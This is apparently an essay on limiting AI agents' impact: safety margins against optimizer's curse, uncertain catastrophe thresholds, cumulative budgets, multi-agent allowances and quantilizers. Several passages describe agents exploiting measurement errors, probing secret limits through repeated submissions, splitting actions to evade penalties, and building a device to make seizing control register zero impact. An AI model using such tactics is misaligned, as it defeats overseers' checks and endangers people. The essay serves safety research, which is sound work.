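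The guarantee holds only if the new run comes from the same process as the calibration runs, and only on average over runs, not in each particular situation. An optimizer can exploit both limits. If designers calibrate an impact measure on randomly chosen plans and the agent then searches for the plan whose impact the measure underestimates most, the calibration errors are a poor guide to the error on that plan.

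A better approach is to calibrate on plans the agent selected with the same search and limit. The recorded errors then include the effect of the optimizer's curse. But the resulting margin lowers the limit, which changes the plans the agent selects, so the designers have to calibrate again.

The method also needs a lot of data to keep catastrophes rare. It needs at least 999 calibration runs for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and almost a million for a rate of 1 in a million. The designers must know the true impact in every run.

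### Checking plans on fresh data

The optimizer's curse is worst when the agent chooses a plan using the same measurements that the designers use to approve it. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates choosing a plan from approving it. The problems it covers include packing items of uncertain weight so that the load stays within its limits in, say, 99% of cases.

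A standard method searches for the best solution that meets the 99% requirement in 1,000 simulated cases. On the two larger sizes of packing problem, none of its solutions met the requirement in a separate test, because they fitted the cases used in the search too closely.

Dumouchelle and colleagues instead generate 1,000 candidate solutions and then test them all on a million new cases. They add a margin to the required success rate of

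√(ln(N/δ) / (2V))

where N is the number of candidates, V is the number of new cases and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. With δ at 5%, the margin is 0.0022, so a candidate has to succeed in 99.22% of the new cases. Every solution they chose this way met the requirement in a further test, at an average cost of at most 0.64% of the best known value.

This margin grows very slowly with the number of candidates, and a million candidates would raise it only to 0.0029. Heavy tails don't matter either, because each case counts only as a success or a failure, however bad the failure is. For AI agents, however, the method needs a simulator that correctly recognizes catastrophe, and an error in the simulator would affect all the new cases.

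A second, independent impact measurement helps in a similar way. A plan measured at 90 with a true impact of 106 would almost certainly measure above the limit the second time. But if the agent can keep submitting plans until one passes both measurements, it is again selecting for errors, this time for plans whose impact both measurements underestimate.

### A rule for sizing the margin

These results suggest a simple rule. The designers choose δ, the chance they will accept that a catastrophic plan passes the limit, and set

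margin = b + t, with t large enough that N · P(error > t) ≤ δ

Here b is the largest shared understatement they cannot rule out, N is the number of catastrophic plans the agent might consider, and P(error > t) is the chance that the measure understates a plan's impact by more than t beyond any shared error. The rule holds even if the remaining errors are correlated, but the margin may then be larger than necessary.

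In the running example, with 1,000 such plans, normal errors, no shared error and δ at 1%, the margin is about 21 and the limit is 79. If the agent again finds 1,000 plans exactly at the limit, the one it chooses has a true impact of about 95. The margin prevents a catastrophe but leaves true harm close to the threshold, because the agent uses up most of the margin by selecting for errors. If the designers also allow for a shared error of 5, the limit falls to 74.

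To use the rule, designers need to know where catastrophe begins, which they usually have to estimate. They also need a bound on N, which is hard to find for an agent that improves a plan step by step instead of comparing a fixed list of plans. Limiting the agent's search would make N smaller.

The hardest requirement to meet is knowing how often very large errors occur. With N at 1,000 and δ at 1%, the designers need to know how large an error occurs once in 100,000 plans. They can estimate the typical error from a few hundred test plans, but they can't tell whether the tail is normal or follows a power law. The table above gives a margin of 21 for a normal tail and 132 for a power law. The relevant errors are also those on catastrophic plans, which designers can test only in simulation.

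## When nobody knows where catastrophe begins

The rule for sizing a safety margin works only if the catastrophe threshold is known, as it is in the running example, where it is 100. Real designers may know only that catastrophe probably begins near 100 but could begin at 60. A hard limit of 90 then looks much less safe. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 140, an agent with an impact of 90 has a 37.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if the impact measure makes no errors.

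Uncertainty about the threshold can also make an agent more cautious, because the risk of catastrophe then rises gradually with impact instead of jumping at a known point. An agent that counts this risk against its plans has a reason to stop well short of the best estimate of the threshold. This works only if the agent's objective includes the loss from a catastrophe, since an agent told only to keep its impact within 90 will go to 90 however unsure its designers are.

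### An uncertain threshold as a penalty

Let F(x) be the probability that the threshold is at or below x. A plan with impact x then causes a catastrophe with probability F(x). If a catastrophe costs L, the expected loss is L · F(x), and the agent maximizes

G(x) − L · F(x)

where G(x) is its gain. This has the same form as the smooth penalties that designers choose by hand, except that beliefs about the threshold determine its shape. One more unit of impact adds about L · f(x) to the expected loss, where f(x) is the probability density of the threshold at x, or roughly the chance that the threshold lies within the next unit. The agent stops where

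G′(x) = L · f(x)

In the running example G′(x) is 10/√x. Suppose a catastrophe costs 1,000, about four times the most the agent can gain.

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 140, its probability density is 1/80 across that range. Impact carries no risk of catastrophe below 60, but each unit above 60 adds 12.5 to the expected loss and at most 1.29 to the gain, so the agent stops at exactly 60. Harm therefore ends up at the lower edge of the uncertain range, just as it ends up at the edge of a free allowance.

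Now suppose the threshold follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. This distribution has no lower bound, so every level of impact carries some risk. At an impact of 50, one more unit adds about 0.1 to the expected loss and 1.4 to the gain. At 63, it adds about 1.26 to each, so the agent stops there, with a 0.7% chance of causing a catastrophe. With a hard limit of 90 and no other penalty, that chance would be 25%.

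A larger loss makes the agent only slightly more cautious. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the agent would stop at about 51. Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no effect as long as the average stays the same, because the calculation uses only the average.

An agent that knows the threshold more precisely moves closer to it. If research cut the standard deviation from 15 to 5, the agent would raise its impact from 63 to about 85, and its chance of causing a catastrophe would fall from 0.7% to 0.2%. But ordinary harm would increase. If each unit of impact does 1.5 units of harm to other people, the agent would do 33 more units of harm and gain only 26 more.

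### What a stronger agent does

The table shows what happens when the agent can get more gain from the same impact while the loss stays at 1,000. Each cell gives the impact the agent chooses and the chance that this impact causes a catastrophe.

| Gain | Threshold uniform from 60 to 140 | Threshold normal around 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60, no risk | 63, 0.7% |
| Doubled | 60, no risk | 67, 1.4% |
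| Ten times | 64, 5% | 80, 9% |
| Fifteen times | 150, certain | 150, almost certain |

At ten times the gain, a 9% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of about 94, which is small next to a gain of nearly 1,800. Only the ratio of gain to loss affects the agent's choice, so an agent with the original gain would take the same risks if its objective counted only a tenth of the true loss.

The last row of the table shows a worse problem. The condition G′(x) = L · f(x) finds the best plan among those with similar impact, but a plan with a very different impact may score higher. The expected loss can't exceed 1,000, so once an agent has almost certainly crossed the threshold, further impact adds gain and hardly any extra loss. At fifteen times the original gain, a plan with an impact of 150 scores about 2,675 after subtracting the loss, while the best plan near the lower end of the range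 scores about 2,607, so the agent accepts a catastrophe. With a normal threshold, this switch comes at about fourteen times the original gain, when the agent's impact jumps from 84 to 150. Designers who had watched the impact rise gradually from 63 to 84 would have little reason to expect the jump.

An objection similar to Hobson's objection to a price applies here. Uncertainty about the threshold restrains a strong optimizer only if the loss in its objective is large compared with anything it might gain, so designers need to either cap the gain or set a separate hard limit.

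### Averaging, planning for the worst, and capping the risk

Designers could handle the uncertainty by averaging over the possible thresholds, as above, by planning for the lowest threshold they consider plausible, or by capping the probability of a catastrophe. The table compares these rules when the threshold is normally distributed.

| Rule | Original gain | Ten times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Average over thresholds, with a loss of 1,000 | 63, 0.7% | 80, 9% |
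| Stay within a lowest plausible threshold of 60 | 60, 0.4% | 60, 0.4% |
| Cap the chance of catastrophe at 1% | 65, 1% | 65, 1% |

Planning for the lowest plausible threshold doesn't require quantifying the loss, and the result doesn't change when the agent improves. But a normal distribution has no lowest value, so somebody has to decide which thresholds are too improbable to count. If one far-fetched hypothesis puts the threshold at 5, an agent that plans for it can do almost nothing.

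A probability cap makes that decision explicit, but an agent can still use all the risk the cap allows. Under a 1% cap, it has no reason to prefer a plan with a 0.1% risk to one with a 1% risk, so it takes the full 1% whenever more impact brings more gain. Raising the cap to 5% would let it increase its impact from 65 to about 75.

Designers can combine a cap with averaging. The agent with the original gain then stays at 63, where the cap has no effect, and the one with ten times the gain stops at 65 instead of 80.

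### Bounding the probability of harm

A probability cap is only as reliable as the agent's probability estimates. An agent that averages over its theories of the world may report a low risk because the one correct theory, which predicts disaster, is outweighed by the others. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a bound that accounts for such minority theories. They compare the problem to a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote may miss a danger, but the committee can't underestimate the risk if it uses the highest estimate any member gives.

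The method first discards the least plausible theories. It ranks theories from most to least probable given the evidence and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound for an action is its highest risk under any remaining theory, and a guardrail rejects every action whose bound exceeds a cap.

In an invented example, an agent has four theories about where catastrophe begins and is considering a plan with an impact of 80.

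| Catastrophe begins at | Probability of the theory |
|---|---|
| 100 | 70% |
| 90 | 20% |
| 75 | 8% |
| 40 | 2% |

Averaging gives the plan a 10% chance of catastrophe. With α at 0.05, the method keeps the first three theories and drops the last, because its 2% is less than 0.05 of the total. Under the third theory, catastrophe is certain at 80, so the guardrail rejects the plan and allows only plans below 75. With α at 0.1, the third theory drops out too, and the plan passes. With α at 0.01, all four theories remain, and the agent has to stay below 40. The method therefore uses the worst plausible threshold, and α defines what counts as plausible.

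Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set and the bound is never too low. Meeting this condition can require a lot of caution. If the true theory started at 10% and the designers want 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.005, which holds the agent in the example to less than 40. The true theory also has to be among those the agent considers.

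One experiment tested several guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions, in which a reward above a certain level set off an explosion that ended the game. Because the agent sought high rewards, the actions it preferred tended to be the most dangerous. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common.

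Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many deaths when the risk cap was 10% per action. Each game could last 25 steps, and an agent that took a 10% risk at every step would have a 93% chance of an explosion.

For larger values of α, the bound was above the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions whose true risk was 50%, it was usually too low. The frequent overestimates came from less dangerous actions, so the overall rate didn't reflect the errors on the actions that mattered most. Bengio and colleagues list an open problem: how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. An agent that pushes toward a cap, searching for high-gain plans with low estimated risk, will tend to find such loopholes for the same reason that it finds plans whose impact the measure understates.

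### Learning the threshold by probing

An agent that survives at an impact of 63 has learned that the threshold is higher than 63. If the threshold is fixed and crossing it causes catastrophe immediately, repeating that impact adds no risk, unlike in the exploding game, where each action brings a new risk. Here, the agent can learn more about the threshold only by exceeding its previous highest impact, which is also the only way it can cause a catastrophe.

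*A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this kind of learning for someone who draws on a resource such as a fish stock or a forest. The resource collapses to a worse state if reserves fall to a threshold whose level is unknown. The best policy depends on the current reserves and the lowest level they have ever reached. While reserves are above that record low, there is no immediate danger and nothing to learn about the threshold.

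Depending on the starting conditions, the best policy may be to let reserves grow before using any, or to take a large amount at once. In some cases no best policy exists. The manager would like to cut reserves to a certain level in one go, but only if this didn't trigger the collapse, which the manager can't know in advance. The closest alternative is to draw reserves down extremely fast while watching for the tipping point, and so find it "as fast as possible". This makes sense in the model because the manager can still use the damaged resource after the collapse. An agent whose objective understates the loss might reason the same way about a true catastrophe, even though the people facing it would not want that.

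Future tasks also make probing more attractive, because the agent can reuse what it learns. Suppose the agent in the running example has ten tasks ahead, uses the same impact for each, and can't continue after a catastrophe. With a normally distributed threshold and a loss of 1,000, its best choice is an impact of about 72, with a 3% risk. For a single task, the best choice is an impact of 63, with a 0.7% risk. Designers could reduce this incentive by giving the agent an objective that covers only the current task.

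Survival is weaker evidence of safety when harm takes time to appear. Décamps and colleagues mention earlier models in which a system crosses its tipping point unnoticed and the disaster comes later. A run of uneventful tasks may then mean only that the consequences haven't arrived, and each further step could increase the danger. The same problem arises when designers raise an allowance gradually and take the absence of visible harm after each increase as a reason to make the next one.

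### Keeping the limit secret

Even when nobody knows the threshold, designers can still hide their chosen limit from the agent. The agent is then uncertain about both the rule and the world.

Suppose designers draw a secret impact limit at random between 60 and 90 and subtract 200 from the agent's score if its impact exceeds the limit. Above 60, each further unit of impact adds about 6.7 to the expected penalty and at most 1.29 to the gain, so the agent stops at 60. Announcing a limit of 60 would have had the same effect. If the agent knows the range, keeping the limit secret has no benefit unless the designers want to keep the option of permitting more.

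An agent may also be able to discover a secret limit. If designers review plans before the agent carries them out, and don't penalize rejections, the agent can submit a plan with an impact in the middle of the possible range, see whether it passes, and repeat with the half that must contain the limit. Eight submissions are enough to locate a limit between 0 and 150 to within one unit. Drawing a new limit for every submission prevents this, but lets the agent resubmit a plan until it passes. If limits are drawn uniformly between 60 and 90, a plan with an impact of 85 passes one time in six, so ten attempts give it an 84% chance of passing at least once. Designers would have to penalize rejections or restrict the number of attempts.

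Secrecy also weakens one of the main arguments for a hard limit, which is that outsiders can read the rule and see when somebody relaxes it. Designers could keep that benefit by showing the limit to an independent reviewer but not to the agent.

### Groups of people facing a threshold

Economists have tested how people behave near uncertain thresholds. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students played a game for money in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common pool, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip in the pool, but lost €15 if the group fell short of a threshold number of chips. Contributing chips corresponds to reducing impact, so a higher total is safer.

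Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then made their actual contributions. In some groups the threshold was 150 chips, and in others it was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Some groups also didn't know how large the loss would be, only that it was between €10 and €20.

| What was uncertain | Average contribution of the group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
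|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

As theory predicts, uncertainty about the loss made no significant difference, while uncertainty about the threshold destroyed cooperation. Players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did, but 82% of them contributed less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98% of players contributed at least what they had pledged.

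The prices in the game explain the collapse. Once a group has reached the uncertain range from 100 to 200, another expensive chip costs €1 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The player who buys it gains only €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 payment, but the ten players together gain €2. If the group decided as one, it would therefore contribute all 200 chips and remove the risk, but each player prefers to leave the cost to others.

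A narrower range makes each chip count for more. By this reasoning, players can sustain cooperation only if the range is at most 15.8 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that prediction with five ranges centered on 150.

| Threshold range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
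|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 groups, the six that fell short of complete safety still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. None of the 140 to 160 groups escaped it. The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups. The three middle rows are new, and their results change where theory predicts they should.

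A later experiment gave less reason to think that reducing uncertainty partway through a game helps. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player started with $40, and if the group's contributions fell short of the threshold, everybody lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the groups that didn't know the threshold received a warning that narrowed the range.

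Hurlstone and colleagues judged all groups against a threshold of $120. By that standard, 90% of groups that knew the threshold succeeded, compared with 30% of those left uncertain. A warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds to $84–156 raised the success rate only to 40%. Narrowing the range to $108–132 raised it to 70%, but with ten groups of each kind, that increase was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups with the narrower warning reached $132 ($22 per player), the amount that guaranteed safety.

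If its objective includes the whole loss, a single AI agent resembles the united group rather than these players, and uncertainty about the threshold makes it more careful. But in the version of Hurlstone and colleagues' game with the widest range, even a united group would do best to contribute about $107 and accept a 56% chance of catastrophe, because complete safety would cost everything the players had.

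The experiments are more relevant to the people who set impact limits. Competing firms face the same incentives as the players when each gains from a looser limit and bears only part of the loss. Doubt about where catastrophe begins makes it harder for them to hold back. They may also overestimate how much impact is safe. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) cites earlier studies in which people who were less sure of the size of a shared resource tended to overestimate it and take too much.

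### Limits at the low end of the range

In *Planetary Boundaries* (2009), Rockström, Steffen and other environmental scientists applied the rule of planning for the lowest plausible threshold to the whole planet. They proposed limits on nine kinds of environmental change, such as climate change and the loss of species. They distinguish a threshold, which is a property of the natural system, from a boundary, which people set at a safe distance from it. For carbon dioxide, they put the threshold somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million and set the boundary at 350, the low end. They acknowledge that choosing the distance is a value judgment about how much risk to accept. They also set each boundary on the assumption that people stay within all the others, because crossing one can move the thresholds for the rest.

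A cautious limit achieves little if nobody enforces it. In 2009, Rockström and colleagues estimated that humanity had already crossed three of the nine boundaries. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) counts seven. Barrett and Dannenberg apply their game to the carbon dioxide range, suggesting countries can agree that 350 ppm is best for everyone and still act in ways that take concentrations past 550 ppm. Designers of an AI agent have an advantage because they can build the limit into its objective.

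Some planetary boundaries have no known global threshold behind them. In *Reply in Nature* (2012), Rockström's institute, the Stockholm Resilience Centre, conceded that there is no evidence of large-scale thresholds for slowly changing variables such as land use, fresh water and nitrogen, though it argued that they are connected to other large-scale thresholds. In *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* (2018), Montoya, Donohue and Pimm object that the idea of a safe operating space for biodiversity is vague and encourages harmful policies, and they ask why a particular global extinction rate should lead to planetary collapse. *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2017) replies that the framework does not depend on tipping points in the living world.

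Hard targets have also drawn criticism in general. On the debate over whether they are worth having, *Boundary issues* mentions a 2009 commentary by the biogeochemist William Schlesinger. One reason to doubt them is that a boundary can permit a lot of slow damage. The proposed phosphorus boundary, for instance, allows the flow into the oceans to reach ten times its natural level. A government that treated this as an allowance could let rivers and lakes deteriorate for decades without exceeding it.

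A low limit on an AI agent has the same weakness. Suppose, as before, that each unit of impact does 1.5 units of harm to other people. Past an impact of 44, further impact does more harm than it adds in gain, and an agent held at 60 because the threshold is uncertain is still well past that point.

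## Adding up harm over time and across agents

In the running example, an agent that stays at an impact of 90 is safe on its own, because the catastrophe threshold is 100. If two such agents work at the same time and their effects add, the total impact is 180, which is past the threshold. A single agent that carries out two such plans in a row also reaches 180, unless the damage from the first plan heals in between.

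Anyone who writes a rule such as "no more than 90 units" therefore has to specify what the 90 units cover. Suppose a company runs five copies of an agent for ten days, and each copy carries out one plan a day and uses its full allowance.

| What the limit of 90 covers | Total impact permitted |
|---|---|
| Each plan | 4,500 |
| All five copies, each day | 900 |
| Each copy, over the ten days | 450 |
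| All five copies, over the ten days | 90 |

A limit on each action would permit even more than 4,500, since one plan can contain many actions.

### Carrying past impact forward

Turner's 2018 version of AUP set one budget for everything an agent does over a long period. The agent makes a plan, takes the first action and then plans again. If the penalty covers only the plan ahead, it leaves out the actions the agent has already taken.

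In Turner's example, each press of a button has an expected utility of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1, so the agent never makes a plan with more than five presses. But if the first five presses happen to achieve nothing, the agent makes a new plan, with the same expected utility and penalty for each press. It can keep pressing indefinitely, or at least until it learns that its expectations are wrong. After 20 presses the penalties add up to 2, twice the maximum utility of any task.

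To fix this, the agent keeps a running total of its past impacts and subtracts it from the score of every plan except doing nothing. Without this exception, the total would lower every score equally and change no decision. With the running total, the fifth press scores 0, the same as doing nothing, and the sixth scores −0.1, so the agent stops.

Turner proved that no later action can reduce the total. An agent therefore can't regain budget by undoing its own work, but it also gets no credit for cleaning up after an accident. As the total grows, the agent turns down more and more useful work. At a total of 0.7, it rejects a plan that would gain 0.6, even if that plan has almost no impact.

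### What a reset permits

Turner's design resets the running total to zero at the end of each epoch, a fixed period much longer than the agent's plans. The suggested length was 100 years. The agent considers only the current epoch, so it has no reason to use up impact preparing for the next one.

Each reset gives the agent a new budget, even if damage from the last epoch remains. With a budget of 90, the agent could cause 90 units of impact just before a reset and another 90 just after. Designers can prevent this with a rolling window, which always counts the most recent 100 years.

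Even a rolling window lets permanent damage build up. If a fraction h of the damage remains after each epoch and the agent adds B units per epoch, the damage approaches B / (1 − h). When half of it remains, B must be below 50 to keep the damage under 100. When 90% remains, B must be below 10. If the damage never heals, any renewing budget eventually leads to catastrophe, so irreversible harm needs a lifetime limit.

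### Splitting a large effect into small ones

A rule that treats each action separately gives an agent a reason to divide its work. The table shows the penalty for 100 units of impact under four of the rules compared earlier, each applied to one action at a time.

| Rule | One action of 100 | Two actions of 50 | Ten actions of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit at 90 | forbidden | 0 | 0 |
| Free allowance of 80, then 2 per unit | 40 | 0 | 0 |
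| Quadratic penalty, 0.04x² | 400 | 200 | 40 |
| Constant price of 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The quadratic penalty restrained a more capable agent better than the linear penalty did, but if the agent splits its work equally among several actions, the total penalty is divided by the number of actions. Designers can prevent this by applying the penalty to the running total of impact, which makes it 400 however the agent divides the work.

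With a constant penalty per unit of impact, an agent can't lower its total penalty by splitting an action into smaller ones, as long as effects add up linearly. It sometimes can when effects compound. Suppose a hospital has three backup generators and an agent sells them to save money. Selling any one has an impact of 5, because two remain, but selling all three has an impact of 100. If the designers measure each sale as though the other two hadn't happened, the agent is penalized for only 15 units. They should instead measure the impact each sale adds to the earlier ones, so that the last sale receives most of the penalty. This still works only if the measure counts the danger as impact before the power fails.

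Splitting can also increase a penalty. In Turner's 2018 design, dividing the same behavior into finer actions could increase the penalty without limit. Turner later reported a tentative solution. A commenter described how an agent could instead avoid the penalty. An agent that needs 100 steps to seize control builds a device that delays it by one step if it acts in a certain way. The delay makes acting and doing nothing look equally good for every goal, so the measured impact is zero at each step and in total.

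### Turning a budget into a limit on each action

A long-term budget is easier to enforce if it determines what the agent may do next. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a filter called CPSS that recalculates the limit before every action:

limit on the next action = (remaining budget / remaining steps) · g

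The factor g is at most 1 and falls when conditions look riskier, for example in dense traffic. If the agent proposes an action above the limit, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

With a budget of 90, ten steps and g = 1, the first limit is 9. An agent that uses only 4 units has 86 left for nine steps, so its next limit is about 9.6. An agent that does nothing for the first nine steps can use all 90 on the last. The rule therefore limits the total but doesn't prevent a burst of harm at the end, which would require a separate cap on each action.

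Tomashevskiy's theorem guarantees that the budget holds when the successive limits add up to no more than the budget. An agent that saves breaks this condition. If it does nothing throughout, the ten limits add up to about 264. The budget still holds, because no limit is ever larger than what remains.

In four driving simulations, the filter cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The filtered cars often drove closer to other vehicles than the unfiltered ones did, using more of the available space. The baseline was the same driving policy without the filter, so the results don't show that dividing up a budget works better than a fixed limit. The guarantee assumes that a sufficiently safe substitute action always exists and that the filter estimates costs correctly.

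*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) addresses the first of these assumptions. In its model, each step does either one unit of damage or none, and the total must stay within a budget in every run, not just on average. For each action, the method computes the smallest remaining budget that would let the agent finish without exceeding it, even in the worst case. The agent may take the action only if it has at least that much left. It also has to track how much damage it has done, because the actions it may take in a given situation depend on the remaining budget.

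The simplest example has two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, while going right ends the run. If damage is limited to 5 units in every run, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right, so it always does the maximum damage allowed. If the limit of 5 applies only to average damage, the best policy without memory goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It does more than 5 units of damage in about a third of runs, and more than 10 in about 13%.

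To use the method, designers need to know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Learning this takes relatively little data unless some outcomes are rare. If the rarest harmful outcome of an action happens once in a million attempts, they need millions of samples of that action in each situation.

Later work extends the approach. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) estimates in advance which actions would be safe at any remaining budget and removes the others before the agent chooses. Sauté RL changes the agent's reward according to how much cost the agent has accumulated. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that requirements that must hold with certainty, like those in Sauté RL, can cause problems for standard training methods.

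### Spending early, late or evenly

When returns diminish, an agent with several similar tasks gains the most by spreading its impact evenly. Suppose the agent in the running example has ten tasks and a total impact budget of 90 units. Using 9 units on each task gains 60 per task, or 600 in all, while using all 90 on one task gains only 190.

An agent that might not get to finish has a reason to use more of its allowed impact early. If there is a 10% chance after each task that the work ends, its best plan gives about 19 units to the first task and 3 to the last. Designers have a reason to want impact held back for later tasks, because they learn about the impact measure as the work goes on. If they discover after three tasks that the measure understates impact, an even schedule leaves 63 units unused, which gives them room to correct the mistake.

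If unused budget expires at a reset, an agent that has waited too long will use what remains on any plan that brings some gain, however small. An agent that has used its whole budget may be unable to respond to an emergency, such as a failing power line on a grid it manages. Spreading the budget evenly over time, capping each action, and keeping a reserve for finishing safely avoids most of these problems, but it gives up some gain when one task is much more valuable than the rest.

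### Several agents with one owner

Impact measures usually cover one agent at a time. The penalty in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* compares the world with what it would be if nobody had switched on that AI. If nine AIs have already caused 90 units of impact, a tenth that adds 15 takes the total past the catastrophe threshold, but its own measured impact is 15. Turner's design penalizes an agent for the impact of copies it makes, but not for the impact of copies that people make.

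Separate baselines can also hide deliberate harm. The post *high impact from low impact* notes that in the asteroid example, one AI could build a helper that behaves well if the other AI is off and wildly if the other AI is on. Because the first AI plans as though the other were off, its measure would rate the helper harmless.

A company that owns all the agents can give them one shared allowance of impact. If ten agents split 90 units equally, they gain 600 in total. If the first to arrive can take as much as it wants, it takes all 90 and the total gain is 190. The company could also penalize each agent about 3.3 per unit, which would lead each to stop at 9. As with a single agent, the penalty can fail if the agents become more capable, so the company also needs a hard limit on their total impact.

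Dividing a joint penalty is harder when harm comes from a combination of actions. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots that do no harm alone but may, for example, block a corridor when several carry large shelves through it. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty. For each robot, it then calculates how much lower the penalty would have been if that robot had changed something it controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. Robots that could have prevented more of the harm get a larger share of the penalty.

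In a test with two real robots, the formula reduced harmful situations from 40% to 10%. A simpler way of sharing the penalty raised them to 47%, because each robot's share was too small to make it avoid harm. The formula also spreads blame quite widely. If the joint penalty is 10, the maximum possible, and one robot could have reduced it by 6 and the other not at all, the formula assigns about 6.2 to the first and 3.8 to the second.

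The method assumes that the robots cooperate and that a monitor already knows which combinations are harmful. In the experiments, each extra robot added less harm than the one before, but near a catastrophe threshold, the last agent to act may add by far the most harm.

Sharing an account doesn't remove errors that the agents have in common. Suppose ten agents each have a measured impact of 9, and the error on each has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the true total exceeds 100 less than 0.1% of the time. If all ten agents make the same error, it does so 16% of the time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves a similar result for agents built on one underlying model: the risk they share doesn't average out, however many agents there are. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model before irreversible harm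 occurs, since monitoring can't undo it. Their numbers are illustrative, and the result assumes that review can't stop the irreversible action in time.

### When the agents have different owners

If several companies' agents contribute to the same total, no single company can enforce a limit on it. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the general point that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default."

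*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents that share a pool of credits for an online service. The pool refills daily, and no agent gains by holding back, so they empty it early and all their work stalls. The report also cites simulations in which language-model agents shared a resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the agents usually depleted it quickly, although they could have used it sustainably.

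Competition undermines voluntary restraint here too, and Nagaraj and Lee find that separate owners also invest too little in prevention. When companies share a platform, Reid and colleagues recommend that its operator hold the account. The operator can set quotas or prices, and can slow or pause every agent when total use gets too high. Reid and colleagues also advise keeping the trigger points secret so that agents can't exploit them.

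On the open internet there may be no such operator, and a limit per agent does little to constrain a person who can register many agents. Reid and colleagues report that researchers could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people. That is an average of about 88 agents per person, so a limit of 90 units per agent would allow the average person nearly 8,000 units. The limit would have to apply to the person, which requires a reliable way to link every agent to its owner. Many agents have no verifiable identity, and nobody can compel their owners to provide one.

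## Limiting how hard the agent searches

Weak agents often stop short of an impact limit because they never find the plans that would reach it. Designers could build in some of that weakness by limiting how hard the agent searches. Taylor et al. (2016) call this mild optimization, where an agent does its task well with plans that are clever enough but not as clever as possible. Game programmers do something similar when they restrict how far ahead a chess program looks so that people have a chance against it.

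Giving the agent less computing power is a crude way to limit its search, since it can also make the agent worse at avoiding accidents. More precise proposals change how the agent chooses among the plans it finds.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as human operators, would choose each plan. The quantilizer ranks these plans by how well they would do on the task and picks at random from the best fraction q, so if q is 0.01, it picks from the top 1%. When q is 1, it only imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer.

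This gives a guarantee about harm. Let D(a) be the base probability of plan a and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Plans outside the top fraction have Q(a) = 0. Plans inside it keep their relative proportions, but their probabilities now have to add up to 1 instead of q, so each one rises by a factor of 1/q. For every plan, therefore,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If h(a) is the harm plan a does, and h(a) is never negative, we can multiply both sides by h(a) and add up over all plans:

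Σₐ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ D(a) h(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This holds even if nobody can measure h.

Suppose 1 base plan in 10,000 is catastrophic and q is 0.01. The top 1% contains 100 of every 10,000 plans. At worst the catastrophic plan is one of those 100, and the quantilizer picks it 1% of the time.

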